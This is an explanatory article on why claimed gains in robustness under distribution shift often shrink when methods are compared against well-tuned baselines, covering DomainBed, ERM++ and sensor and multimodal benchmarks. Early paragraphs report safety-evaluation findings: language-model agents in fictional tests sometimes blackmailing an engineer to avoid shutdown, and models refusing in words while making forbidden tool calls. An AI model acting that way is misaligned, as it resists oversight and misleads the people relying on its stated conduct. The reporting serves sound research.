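# Why claimed gains in robustness under distribution shift often vanish on rigorous comparison

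## What are distribution shift, robustness and a claimed gain?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. A tumour detector trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals may do worse at another hospital, and software that identifies animals in wildlife-camera pictures may do worse on pictures from new cameras. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets with such shifts, and on all ten, ordinary training gave substantially lower performance on the unfamiliar data. Robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate, or to keep behaving safely, when the data shift. Researchers who propose a way to improve robustness usually support it with a claimed gain, which is a report that their method scored higher than a simpler one, the baseline, on data unlike the training data.

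A program trained on photographs may have to name the object in a pencil sketch. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a standard dataset for this problem, PACS, which has 9,991 images in seven categories (dogs, guitars, houses and so on) and four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). A person can recognize a dog in any of these styles. The models tested in the paper lost 20.2% accuracy on average when the style was missing from their training images.

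The second example concerns language models, which first learn from an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then from smaller sets of examples that shape their behaviour (fine-tuning). When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the fine-tuning data meant to make them helpful and harmless consisted of ordinary chats. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a database. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes took extreme actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reliance on chat data in fine-tuning.

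The same gap appears with less dramatic requests. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools available. Under ordinary prompting, between 10% and 52% of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The model with the 10% rate seldom used tools, but every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. In an earlier paper, *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six frontier models they tested sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call in the same exchange.

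### Datasets, domains and ordinary training

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train models on the training set, choose between them using the validation set, and measure the chosen model on the test set. Model selection includes choosing the variant of the method, the hyperparameters, and the checkpoint, which is the point in training at which they save the model. Hyperparameters are settings that the researchers fix rather than the model learns, such as the size of each learning step. Even with every setting fixed, two training runs produce somewhat different models, because each starts from a different random point, set by its seed.

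In the textbook case, the training, validation and test sets all come from the same source, so a good validation score is a reasonable sign of a good test score. PACS is designed to break that link. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the usual setup, in which researchers train on three of the styles (say, photographs, paintings and cartoons) and test on the fourth (sketches). Li and colleagues kept a tenth of the images in the three training styles for validation and tested on all the images in the fourth. Their validation images were therefore in-distribution, meaning from the same source as the training set, while their test images were out-of-distribution.

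Those two labels only have meaning relative to a specific training set. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so when photographs were the "unseen" style, they were new only relative to the fine-tuning set. This probably helps to explain why *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports 97.8% accuracy on unseen photographs and 79.1% on unseen sketches with the same training procedure. Similarly, an agent scenario can be very different from the chats in a language model's safety training but quite similar to science fiction stories in its pretraining text.

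Each style in PACS is a domain, meaning one source of data for a task. In other datasets, a domain may be a hospital, a camera or a region. Domain generalization means training a model to do well on a domain it never saw in training. Training on photographs alone and testing on sketches is the harder, single-source version. Most research uses several sources because, as the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) explains, a model can then learn patterns that stay stable across them.

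The obvious way to train on several domains is to pool all the examples and forget where each came from. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard baseline:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, such as an image, $y_i$ is its correct label and $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and $n$ is the number of training examples across all domains. Training looks for the model $\hat f$ with the smallest average loss. Li and colleagues use a slight variant that averages within each domain first and then across domains, so that a small domain counts as much as a large one. Neither formula involves sketches, so ERM does well on them only if whatever lowers the loss on photographs, paintings and cartoons also works on sketches. A purpose-built method has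 to show that it can do better on sketches than ERM does.

Domain adaptation is a related but easier problem, because the method may use data from the test domain during training, typically without labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes one way to use this data, which is to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, then give more weight in the ERM average to the training examples that look most like test inputs. This works only if every kind of test input had some chance of appearing in training. If sketches had no chance, the correct weight for them would be infinite. A method that has seen a thousand unlabelled sketches has information that a domain generalization method lacks, so comparing the two gives little evidence about which idea is better.

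### Shifts in the inputs and shifts in the labelling rule

Moving from photographs to sketches changes what the inputs look like but not the rule for labelling them. The input distribution $p(x)$ changes, while $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In a concept shift, the labelling rule itself changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a soft drink that has different names in different parts of the United States.

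Many failures under shift come from a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in training but may fail elsewhere. Researchers build some test datasets around such a correlation. In Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, the relation between a digit's colour and its label differs between domains, so a model that relies on colour will misclassify digits when that relation changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz separate this dataset from PACS and the others in their comparison because in those the domain alters the images but probably carries no information about how images map to labels.

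The distinction between a shift in inputs and a change in the labelling rule is not always clear. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in the rule is ill-defined where test inputs never occur in training. If the training set holds only photographs, for example, it contains no rule for labelling pencil sketches, so there is nothing to compare with the test rule. People call the rule unchanged because they would label both a photograph and a sketch of a dog "dog", but that knowledge comes from outside the data. The agent example is similar. A model should refuse a harmful request with or without tools, so only the inputs appear to have shifted. But with tools, the model has to refuse by not taking an action, which chat training may never have covered.

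Every robustness method depends on an assumption about what stays constant across the shift. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped while the pictures stayed the same, no method could detect the change from the pictures alone, let alone correct for it. A gain is evidence that relying on the method's assumption helped on the shifts tested.

### What goes into a claimed gain

A claimed gain is the difference between two measured scores. Li and colleagues proposed a new network design along with their dataset, PACS. The design scored 69.21% on PACS, averaged over the four choices of unseen style, and the same pretrained network with plain pooled training scored 67.05%, so the claimed gain is 2.16 percentage points. The gain was larger on sketches (57.51% against 54.07%), but the baseline was slightly ahead on paintings.

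It is tempting to read the 2.16 points as the value of the new design. They are that only if the two runs differed in nothing else, and in general four things feed into such a number: the method's idea, any advantage in tuning and resources, any advantage from selection, and noise. Write $A(m,r,s)$ for the score that method $m$ would get on average over many repetitions, given resources $r$ (data, computing power, network size, tuning effort) and a rule $s$ for selecting the reported model. With $N$ for the new method and $B$ for the baseline, the reported gain $G$ is

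$$
\begin{aligned}
G={}&\big[A(N,r_N,s_N)-A(B,r_N,s_N)\big] &&\text{the method's idea}\\
&+\big[A(B,r_N,s_N)-A(B,r_B,s_N)\big] &&\text{tuning and resources}\\
&+\big[A(B,r_B,s_N)-A(B,r_B,s_B)\big] &&\text{selection}\\
&+(\varepsilon_N-\varepsilon_B) &&\text{noise}
\end{aligned}
$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is the luck in one measured score. The middle terms cancel, so the sum is simply the difference between the two published numbers. Say the new method scores 60 on sketches and the baseline 55. If the baseline reaches 56 under the new method's selection rule, and 59 once it also gets the same resources, then selection was worth one point and resources three. One point is left for the idea and noise to share. Equalizing resources before selection could give somewhat different parts, so this is bookkeeping more than a law. The first line is still the one that matters to anybody deciding whether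 to adopt the idea, and measuring it takes a matched baseline, one with the same data budget, compute and tuning effort as the new method.

Resources can raise accuracy far more than a new method does. In their DomainBed comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 79.1% on sketches from ERM, about 25 points above the ERM figure from 2017. They credit a bigger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning. The new design of 2017 had gained 3.4 points on sketches. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises researchers for often proposing many changes at once without testing them separately, which hides the cases where one change, or the tuning, produced the whole gain. Weak baselines remain common. In research on graph-structured data such as molecules, 67.1% of the papers analysed in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) report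 a result for at least one method that is well below a value already published for it.

Selection is easier to overlook because it happens after training. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, isolated its effect. They trained 36,000 models, in batches of 30 hyperparameter settings, and picked the best of each batch once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. The difference in test accuracy between the two picks is the advantage gained by selecting on the test set. This advantage was real on all five benchmarks but often small compared with other sources of randomness. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set, but comparing a model tuned that way with one tuned on validation data was still unfair.

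Fregonara and colleagues' reassuring result probably does not extend to domain generalization. They drew validation and test examples from one pool, so mostly the same settings did well on both sets. If the validation set contains photographs and the test set contains sketches, the best settings for each may differ greatly. Oracle selection, which uses data from the test domain, can then improve test performance much more.

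Many researchers estimate noise by repeating their training with a few different seeds and reporting the spread. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that the random starting weights contribute only a small part of the variation, much less than the random split of the data into training and test sets. Error bars over seeds alone are therefore too narrow. Tests of language models often add another source of error because a second language model, the LLM judge, grades the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined 60 published improvements on such tests that could be converted to a common five-point scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points, about the size of the measurement error.

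In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), fine-tuning on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, cut harmful tool use by 19.6 percentage points in one model, 54.8 in another and 61.5 in a third. Drops that large are unlikely to be luck alone, but each model had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The same recipe also did not transfer cleanly to every model.

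Even a gain that comes entirely from the idea is established only for the shift on which it was measured. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven datasets from other sources. One model scored 86.0% on the first of these and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. They then checked whether beating the accuracy predicted from in-distribution performance on one dataset went with beating it on the others. The relation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, depending on the model, with no overall pattern. Koh and colleagues cite an image-recognition method that improved robustness on a standard dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

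Developers cannot test a language model's safety behaviour in every situation where it is used, so their confidence in it depends on results from a few tests carrying over to the rest. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios resembling their test for misaligned actions. Its score on that test improved, but it showed no less misalignment in separate audits that were not used in training.

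## What happened when domain generalization methods were compared on equal terms?

Between 2017 and 2019, the best published accuracy on PACS rose from 69.2% to 84.5%. By then researchers had published more than thirty domain generalization methods, but their papers used different networks, datasets and rules for selecting the reported model, so it was unclear how much of the 15-point rise came from the methods themselves. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran eight of the methods alongside ERM under identical conditions, and none beat ERM's average by as much as one point. Other researchers have since run similar comparisons on motion-sensor and video data and found more mixed results.

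### How the methods change ordinary training

An image-recognition network first turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and then classifies the features. Many domain generalization methods keep ERM's loss and add a penalty to it:

$$\min_f\;\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}R_d(f)+\lambda\,\Omega(f)$$

Here $D$ is the number of training domains and $R_d(f)$ is the average loss on domain $d$. The penalty $\Omega(f)$ grows when the model behaves differently across domains in some respect, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. With $\lambda=0$, the objective is ERM with every domain weighted equally.

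Feature-matching methods penalize differences between the features of, say, photographs and cartoons. CORAL compares the mean $\mu_d$ and the covariance matrix $C_d$ of the features in each pair of domains:

$$\Omega=\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\lVert\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\rVert^2+\lVert C_d-C_{d'}\rVert^2\Big)$$

MMD uses a more general distance between distributions. DANN trains a second network to predict an image's domain from its features, and trains the first network to produce features that make this prediction fail. C-DANN does the same separately for each class, so that the features of dogs in photographs match those of dogs in cartoons.

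Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features $\phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every training domain at once:

$$w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_d(w'\circ\phi)\quad\text{for every training domain } d$$

The colour of a digit in Colored MNIST fails this condition, because the best way to use colour differs between domains.

Worst-group training (Group DRO) gives extra weight to the training domains with the largest errors. Meta-learning (MLDG) simulates the shift by treating some training domains as unseen and favouring updates that also improve performance on them. Mixup trains on blended pairs of images from different domains, along with their blended labels.

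### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote the DomainBed software to run all of these methods under one set of rules. Their July 2020 preprint covers ERM and the eight methods above on seven datasets. These are PACS, two more collections of objects in different styles (Office-Home and DomainNet), photographs pooled from four sources (VLCS), wildlife-camera pictures from different locations (Terra Incognita), and two sets of handwritten digits (Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST).

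For every dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time and trained on the rest. For each algorithm and each hidden domain, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, trained a model with each, and applied the same selection rule to the 20 results. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

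They first compared ERM with the best published results. In the table and the other DomainBed results here, the ERM model reported is the one that did best on validation images from the training domains.

| Dataset | Best earlier published accuracy (%) | ERM in DomainBed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 67.5 |

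ERM has the higher average on all four datasets, though not on every domain. On PACS cartoons, for example, the earlier method is ahead by 79.4% to 78.0%. But this first comparison is also unequal, this time in ERM's favour, because most of the earlier work on PACS and VLCS used a smaller network. It shows that better ordinary training could match every previously published method on average accuracy, but not whether the earlier ideas helped.

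The second comparison is the one on equal terms, with the same networks, image augmentations, number of trials and selection rule for everybody.

| Method | Average over seven datasets (%) | Difference from ERM | Largest gain over ERM on one dataset | Largest loss on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.2 | +0.2 | +1.1 (Office-Home) | −0.8 (Terra Incognita) |
| Mixup | 67.1 | +0.1 | +1.7 (Terra Incognita) | −1.6 (DomainNet) |
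| ERM | 67.0 | | | |
| MLDG | 66.8 | −0.2 | +0.7 (Office-Home) | −1.1 (Terra Incognita) |
| MMD | 66.8 | −0.2 | +2.1 (Terra Incognita) | −1.8 (DomainNet) |
| DANN | 66.4 | −0.6 | +1.3 (VLCS) | −2.8 (DomainNet) |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | −0.9 | +0.8 (VLCS) | −2.9 (PACS) |
| IRM | 66.0 | −1.0 | +0.7 (VLCS, Terra Incognita) | −5.5 (DomainNet) |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | −1.5 | +0.1 (Rotated MNIST) | −7.5 (DomainNet) |

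Only CORAL and Mixup scored higher than ERM, and their margins were too small to matter. No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under the two other selection rules that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried, either. They expanded the comparison to fourteen algorithms for the version published at ICLR in 2021, and again none beat ERM by more than one point.

The one-point ceiling applies to averages across datasets, and some methods gained more on single datasets. MMD gained 2.1 points on Terra Incognita, but the standard error of its score there is 1.4 points. Mixup's 1.5-point gain on Office-Home seems more reliable. But testing eight methods on seven datasets makes 56 comparisons, each based on only three repeats, so a few differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

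Most of the deficit of IRM and Group DRO relative to ERM comes from DomainNet. Without that dataset, ERM averages 71.3%, IRM 71.1% and Group DRO 70.9%. IRM's 5.5-point loss on DomainNet shows that the penalty hurt accuracy at the settings that the search tried and the selection rule picked. It doesn't show that IRM must do worse than ERM there, since a penalty method turns into ERM as the penalty weight $\lambda$ goes to zero.

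Colored MNIST is the most surprising case, because it comes from the paper that proposed IRM. In one of its three domains, the link between colour and label is reversed. When that domain was held out for testing, ERM scored 10.0% and IRM 10.1%, while random guessing would give about 50%. IRM recovered much of the lost accuracy only under oracle selection.

### What Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not claim

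Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that their result does not refute earlier papers, since a competing method might also improve with a bigger network and careful tuning. They tested that possibility for the eight methods in DomainBed, but not for most of the thirty-odd others in their literature review. They also left open whether ERM already performed as well as any method could on these datasets, or whether it and the alternatives all performed equally badly.

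They also doubted the datasets, because in practice somebody who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled cartoons. More fundamentally, the training data can't confirm a method's assumption about what stays constant, so a method may fail on these seven datasets and still suit a problem where its assumption holds.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies in which pooled ERM proved hard to beat, but it also proves that pooled ERM is suboptimal under one kind of shift, where a variant of ERM that uses information about the domains can do strictly better. ERM's strong record therefore comes from the datasets and methods that researchers have tried, and no theorem guarantees it.

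### A new method on the same image datasets

Gupta and Sethi (2026) largely reproduced the DomainBed figures for ERM when they retrained it on four of the datasets for *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*. They got 85.9% on PACS, 77.2% on VLCS and 47.1% on Terra Incognita, all within about 0.2 points of the 2020 DomainBed preprint, and 70.2% on Office-Home, which is 2.7 points higher.

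Gupta and Sethi tested a method that rescales the features of each training domain by a learned factor, an idea loosely inspired by curved geometry. In 384 runs, ERM scored higher on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Gupta and Sethi do not claim that ERM is really better, because their main statistical test can't give a p-value below 0.125 with only four datasets. But they also found no sign that the new method is better.

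They also ran the method's own training code with all the new components switched off. The full method beat this version by 0.7 points on PACS and 1.0 on VLCS. A paper that used only this control could have reported two gains out of four, even though plain ERM beats both versions on both datasets. A bug in the code kept one of the intended loss terms at zero, so the result applies to this implementation and not to geometric methods in general.

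### Recognizing activities from motion sensors

Software can use signals from a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope to infer whether someone is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. These signals change when the phone is worn on the shin instead of the waist, or when another research group collects the data with other people and devices. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran 410,400 experiments on these two shifts. They treated six datasets as domains in one set of tests and four body positions in the other. In each set, they trained four network architectures with thirteen training objectives, including ERM, and selected models using only the training domains.

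On unfamiliar datasets, none of the twelve alternatives was significantly more accurate than ERM, and several were significantly less accurate. The best, ERM++, beat ERM by 0.8 points. On unfamiliar body positions, no objective differed significantly from ERM. Napoli and Borin also counted how often each objective beat plain ERM across all hyperparameter settings, including those the selection rule would not have picked. ERM++ did so in 52.9% of runs, and every other objective did so in fewer than half.

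ERM++ is still ordinary training on pooled data, but it adds a warm-up phase for the classifier, more controlled fine-tuning and an average of the model's weights from different points in training. If it outperforms domain generalization methods, that supports careful training rather than any theory about domains.

Most of the gains that survived in this study came from changing something other than the training objective. One modification, DDG, builds the network's filters anew for each input by combining learned templates. With plain ERM training, it raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by a statistically significant 1.4 points on average. With a transformer, one of the four architectures, it added 5.7 points on unfamiliar datasets and 6.5 on unfamiliar positions. DDG also gives the network more parameters, which may explain part of the gain. Two other architectural changes, MixStyle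 and EFD-Mix, lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 1.9 and 3.4 points. Pretraining on unlabelled sensor data from the training domains raised accuracy on unfamiliar positions by 1.9 points with the best technique tested.

Combining methods did better still. ERM++ with DDG reached 70.5% on unfamiliar datasets, 2.9 points above plain ERM, and adding a form of pretraining gave 52.5% on unfamiliar positions, a gain of 4.9 points. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by accuracy on the test domains, so the winners were partly lucky. But luck alone is unlikely to explain why DDG appears in all ten of the best combinations for datasets and nine of the ten best for positions.

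In an earlier comparison, *HAROOD*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025) trained 88,320 networks with sixteen methods on six sets of body-sensor data. With convolutional networks and training-domain validation, ERM ranked only 11th overall, but it was the most accurate method when the sensor moved to a new part of the body, and ERM++ ranked first. When Lu and colleagues switched to transformers, ERM++ fell to 14th, and two methods that had ranked 12th and 14th rose into the top three.

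Some of the differences in HAROOD are large, though ranks can exaggerate small ones. In one test, Lu and colleagues cut recordings of muscle signals into four successive segments and held out each segment in turn, training on the other three. With windows of 200 sensor readings, ERM scored 72.8% on average and Fish, a method that favours training steps that help several domains at once, scored 79.0%. Fish's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 with windows of 100. Another method, VREx, was 12.7 points behind ERM with the shortest windows and half a point ahead with the longest, so a researcher who tested only one window length could have found VREx either much worse than ERM or slightly better.

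HAROOD also suggests that giving every method the same tuning effort, though fair, may be too little for some of them. MLDG scored only about 25% on the muscle signals, although it had been level with ERM in DomainBed. Lu and colleagues suspect that their hyperparameter search missed the settings it needs. The comparison may also have understated LAG and DDLearn, two methods designed for activity recognition. They fell well short of the dominance reported in their original papers, ranking 12th and 15th with convolutional networks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they made to fit the two methods into the common code may be responsible.

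### MMDG-Bench and the word "marginal"

Some models take in several kinds of data at once, such as the video and sound of a person cooking. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight methods made for such data. They trained 7,402 networks on the 95 cross-domain tasks in their benchmark, MMDG-Bench. For each method, they tried the default hyperparameters and ten random alternatives, chose the best setting by validation on the training domains, and averaged its results over three seeds.

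They conclude that the specialized methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. Their results support this for only some tasks. The table covers four groups of tests, with video and sound as the inputs for the two action datasets. The domains in HAC are humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same actions, and those in EPIC-Kitchens are three kitchens. The motor data come from machines under four operating conditions, and the sentiment data from collections of video clips in different languages. The average gain uses the scores of all eight methods.

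| Test | ERM (%) | Best specialized method (%) | Gain of the best | Average gain of all eight | Model trained on the test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 65.63 | 66.60 (MOOSA) | +0.97 | −1.3 | 75.22 |
| HAC actions | 68.93 | 70.95 (MOOSA) | +2.02 | +0.6 | 92.81 |
| EPIC-Kitchens actions | 59.78 | 64.87 (MBCD) | +5.09 | +3.0 | 71.05 |
| Motor faults | 69.90 | 78.23 (MOOSA) | +8.33 | +3.3 | 99.87 |

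Calling the gains "marginal" is accurate for the sentiment result, where four of the eight methods did worse than ERM, but not for EPIC-Kitchens. There, a model trained directly on the test kitchen beats ERM by 11.3 points, and MBCD closes 45% of that gap without seeing the test kitchen. On motor faults, MOOSA closes 28% of a much larger gap.

The best of eight methods has an unfair advantage over a single baseline, because one of them will usually do well by luck. But the average gain across the eight is about 3 points on both EPIC-Kitchens and motor faults, so the gains there don't depend on picking the winner afterwards. Three of the methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) also had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten settings with several training domains, counting each combination of video, sound and motion data separately. Those settings overlap heavily, so they are much weaker evidence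 than ten independent tests, but this is still a better record than any method had in DomainBed.

More seriously, the ranking changes with the task. MBCD, which uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher, was best on EPIC-Kitchens but worst on motor faults, where it scored 0.8 points below the ERM baseline.

The gains depend on the network too. Dong and colleagues repeated the two action tests with transformer networks and five of the methods, including ERM. MBCD's lead over ERM on EPIC-Kitchens fell from 5.09 points to 0.69. Both methods did worse with transformers, but MBCD dropped further, from 64.9% to 56.7%, while ERM dropped from 59.8% to 56.0%. On HAC, the best method, JAT, led ERM by 1.50 points. MOOSA, which had been consistent with the original networks, fell behind ERM on both datasets.

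For HAC with the original networks, Dong and colleagues point out that MOOSA's 2.02-point gain over ERM is comparable to the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 1.26 for MOOSA and 1.59 for ERM). This may slightly understate the evidence, because an average over three seeds is more precise than a single run. The gain is about 1.7 times its standard error, and MOOSA ranked above ERM with each of the three seeds, which suggests a small advantage.

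Dong and colleagues also argue that their limited tuning can't have produced their main finding, because it handicaps every method equally. This is doubtful. A method that adds several hyperparameters has more combinations to explore in the same ten trials, so a short search probably hurts it more than it hurts ERM. The specialized methods might do somewhat better with more tuning.

Even so, the largest gains in MMDG-Bench came from training on more domains. Training ERM on two kitchens instead of one raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, compared with 5.1 for switching from ERM to the best specialized method. For motors, training on three operating conditions instead of one added 27.3 points, compared with 8.3 for the best method. The choice of pretrained model can matter just as much. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, scored 91.1% on HAC without training on the task,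 about 20 points above the best specialized method. On EPIC-Kitchens, though, the best general-purpose model used this way reached only 39.7%, far below ERM.

### How often the gains survived

Methods that change only the training objective have a poor record. The DomainBed preprint, Gupta and Sethi, and Napoli and Borin together tested alternatives to ERM 21 times, sometimes testing the same method on different data, and no test found a reliable overall advantage. Alternatives did better in HAROOD and MMDG-Bench, with leads of 5 points or more on particular tasks, but those leads often shrank or passed to another method when the network, window length or dataset changed. Among the single changes that Napoli and Borin tested, DDG most clearly kept its advantage, but it alters the network itself.

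These counts show how many methods beat ERM on equal terms, but not how much of each original claim was false. Measuring that would require reproducing each paper's original result and then equalizing one condition at a time, which none of the five comparisons did for the published methods it tested.

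## How much of a gain is due to a weak baseline?

Researchers who propose a new method usually tune it carefully, but they often copy the baseline's score from an older paper. The older model may have been smaller, or trained on less varied images, for fewer steps or with hardly any tuning, and the claimed gain then includes the effects of these differences. On the standard image datasets, a better recipe for ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), raised average accuracy by about 5 points, which is more than any specialized method in the same comparison had gained over the earlier ERM baseline.

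### Copied scores

*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives both copied and re-run scores for two methods on the wildlife-camera dataset Terra Incognita. In the copied scores, IB-ERM, which adds a penalty on the amount of information in the features, leads ERM by 10.3 points (56.4% to 46.1%). When the researchers trained both methods themselves, the lead was 1.3 points (50.3% to 49.0%).

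The weak baseline explains only about a third of the 9-point drop in IB-ERM's gain over ERM, because ERM's score rose by 2.9 points while IB-ERM's fell by 6.1. A different selection rule may have caused some of that fall. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM's score on this dataset rises from 46.1% to 53.0% with oracle selection.

Outdated baselines can make a large difference in graph learning too. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* estimates that replacing a baseline's score in a paper with its best published score would shrink its gap to the best known method by at least half in 38.5% of cases. This figure is probably somewhat too high, since the best of many published scores is partly lucky and the automated pipeline may merge results from incompatible tests. Outdated scores were less common on a group of datasets with a manually maintained leaderboard, where researchers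 can easily look up the current numbers.

### Four possible reasons for ERM's strength in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected four reasons why their ERM matched or beat the published methods: a larger network, stronger image augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, the full set of digits instead of the usual 1,000 images. In the 2021 version of their paper, they tested the first two by training ERM with two network sizes, with and without augmentation. These are the averages over the five datasets on which they varied the network and augmentation:

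| Network | Without augmentation (%) | With augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (smaller) | 57.4 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-50 (larger) | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The larger network adds slightly over 5 points, and augmentation adds less than 1. The paper reports 3.7 and 0.5 because its averages include the two handwritten-digit datasets, where neither the network nor the augmentation changed.

Nearly all the benefit of augmentation came from Terra Incognita, where it added about 5 points. On Office-Home, results were about 1 point worse with it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the networks had already seen augmented images during pretraining, so this test understates what augmentation contributes overall.

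The other two factors are harder to judge. The full set of digits affects only Rotated MNIST, where ERM was just 0.8 points ahead of the best published result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that trying more than 20 hyperparameter combinations did not help much, but tuning can matter a lot elsewhere. Brigato and colleagues (2021), as cited by Fregonara and colleagues, found that a baseline beat several specialized methods after they tuned only its learning rate, weight decay and batch size.

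### ERM++, change by change

DomainBed's search covered the learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, but it left other parts of training fixed. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept ERM's loss and changed those other parts:

- **Weight averaging:** the final model uses the average of the network's weights over the course of training.
- **Full data:** after using the validation images to choose the length of training, the researchers train again on all the images, including those.
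- **Warm start:** the new classification layer trains alone for several hundred steps, so that its large early errors don't damage the pretrained features.
- **Training length:** training continues until validation accuracy stops improving, with smaller learning steps after each of the first two plateaus. It can last up to four times as long as in DomainBed.
- **Pretrained weights:** the network starts from AugMix, a version of ResNet-50 whose pretraining taught it to give consistent predictions for altered copies of an image.
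- **Normalization:** the layers that rescale the network's features use statistics from the new training images instead of keeping those from pretraining.

Teterwak and colleagues measured the effect of each change both by adding the changes one at a time and by removing each from the finished recipe. The figures are percentage points of average accuracy on five datasets with a ResNet-50.

| Change | Gain when added, in this order | Loss when removed from ERM++ |
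|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Full data | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Warm start | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Training length | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Pretrained weights | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Normalization | (in the starting model) | 0.6 |

Weight averaging matters most by either measure. How much the other changes help depends on what else is in the recipe. On DomainNet, for example, full data added 0.4 points when it was the second change, but removing it from the finished recipe lowered the score by 5.0 points.

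According to the paper's abstract, ERM++ improves on earlier ERM baselines by "over 5%" with a ResNet-50 and "over 15%" with a ViT-B/16, a transformer. Both figures are percentage points. With the ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.9%, a gain of 5.2 points, or about 8% in relative terms. The gain is 4.7 points if the baseline is instead the 64.2% ERM score in the paper's main table. With the transformer, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 78.6%, a gain of 17.5 points, or 29% in relative terms.

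The pretrained weights can matter more than the rest of the recipe. With the transformer, ERM++ reached 78.6% from DINOv2 weights and 65.3% from ImageNet weights. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had suggested that, for networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet mainly determines accuracy on new domains. Teterwak and colleagues found an exception in one set of ResNet-50 weights, which was more accurate on ImageNet than the AugMix weights (80.4% against 79.0%) but 6.1 points less accurate on new domains.

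The ERM baseline in DomainBed was under-tuned despite a careful search. The search covered only four settings, so extending it could not have found improvements that came from changing anything else. On many datasets, validation accuracy was still rising when training reached DomainBed's step limit. The comparison was still fair, since every method had the same limits, but the under-tuned baseline made it easier for later methods to show gains. Some of them beat ERM by up to 3.9 points, and ERM++ then outperformed the best of them by 68.9% to 68.1%.

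That last lead also comes from an unequal comparison. ERM++ scores 67.6% without the AugMix weights and 67.7% without the extra training on validation images, and the earlier methods had neither advantage. Teterwak and colleagues also chose AugMix after comparing the candidates' accuracy on unseen domains, which is a mild form of oracle selection. It is fairer to say that ordinary training roughly tied with the best specialized methods. Even a tie counts against those methods, because some need far more computation. DIWA, which scored 68.0%, took about 15 times as much as a shorter version of ERM++ that scored 68.4%.

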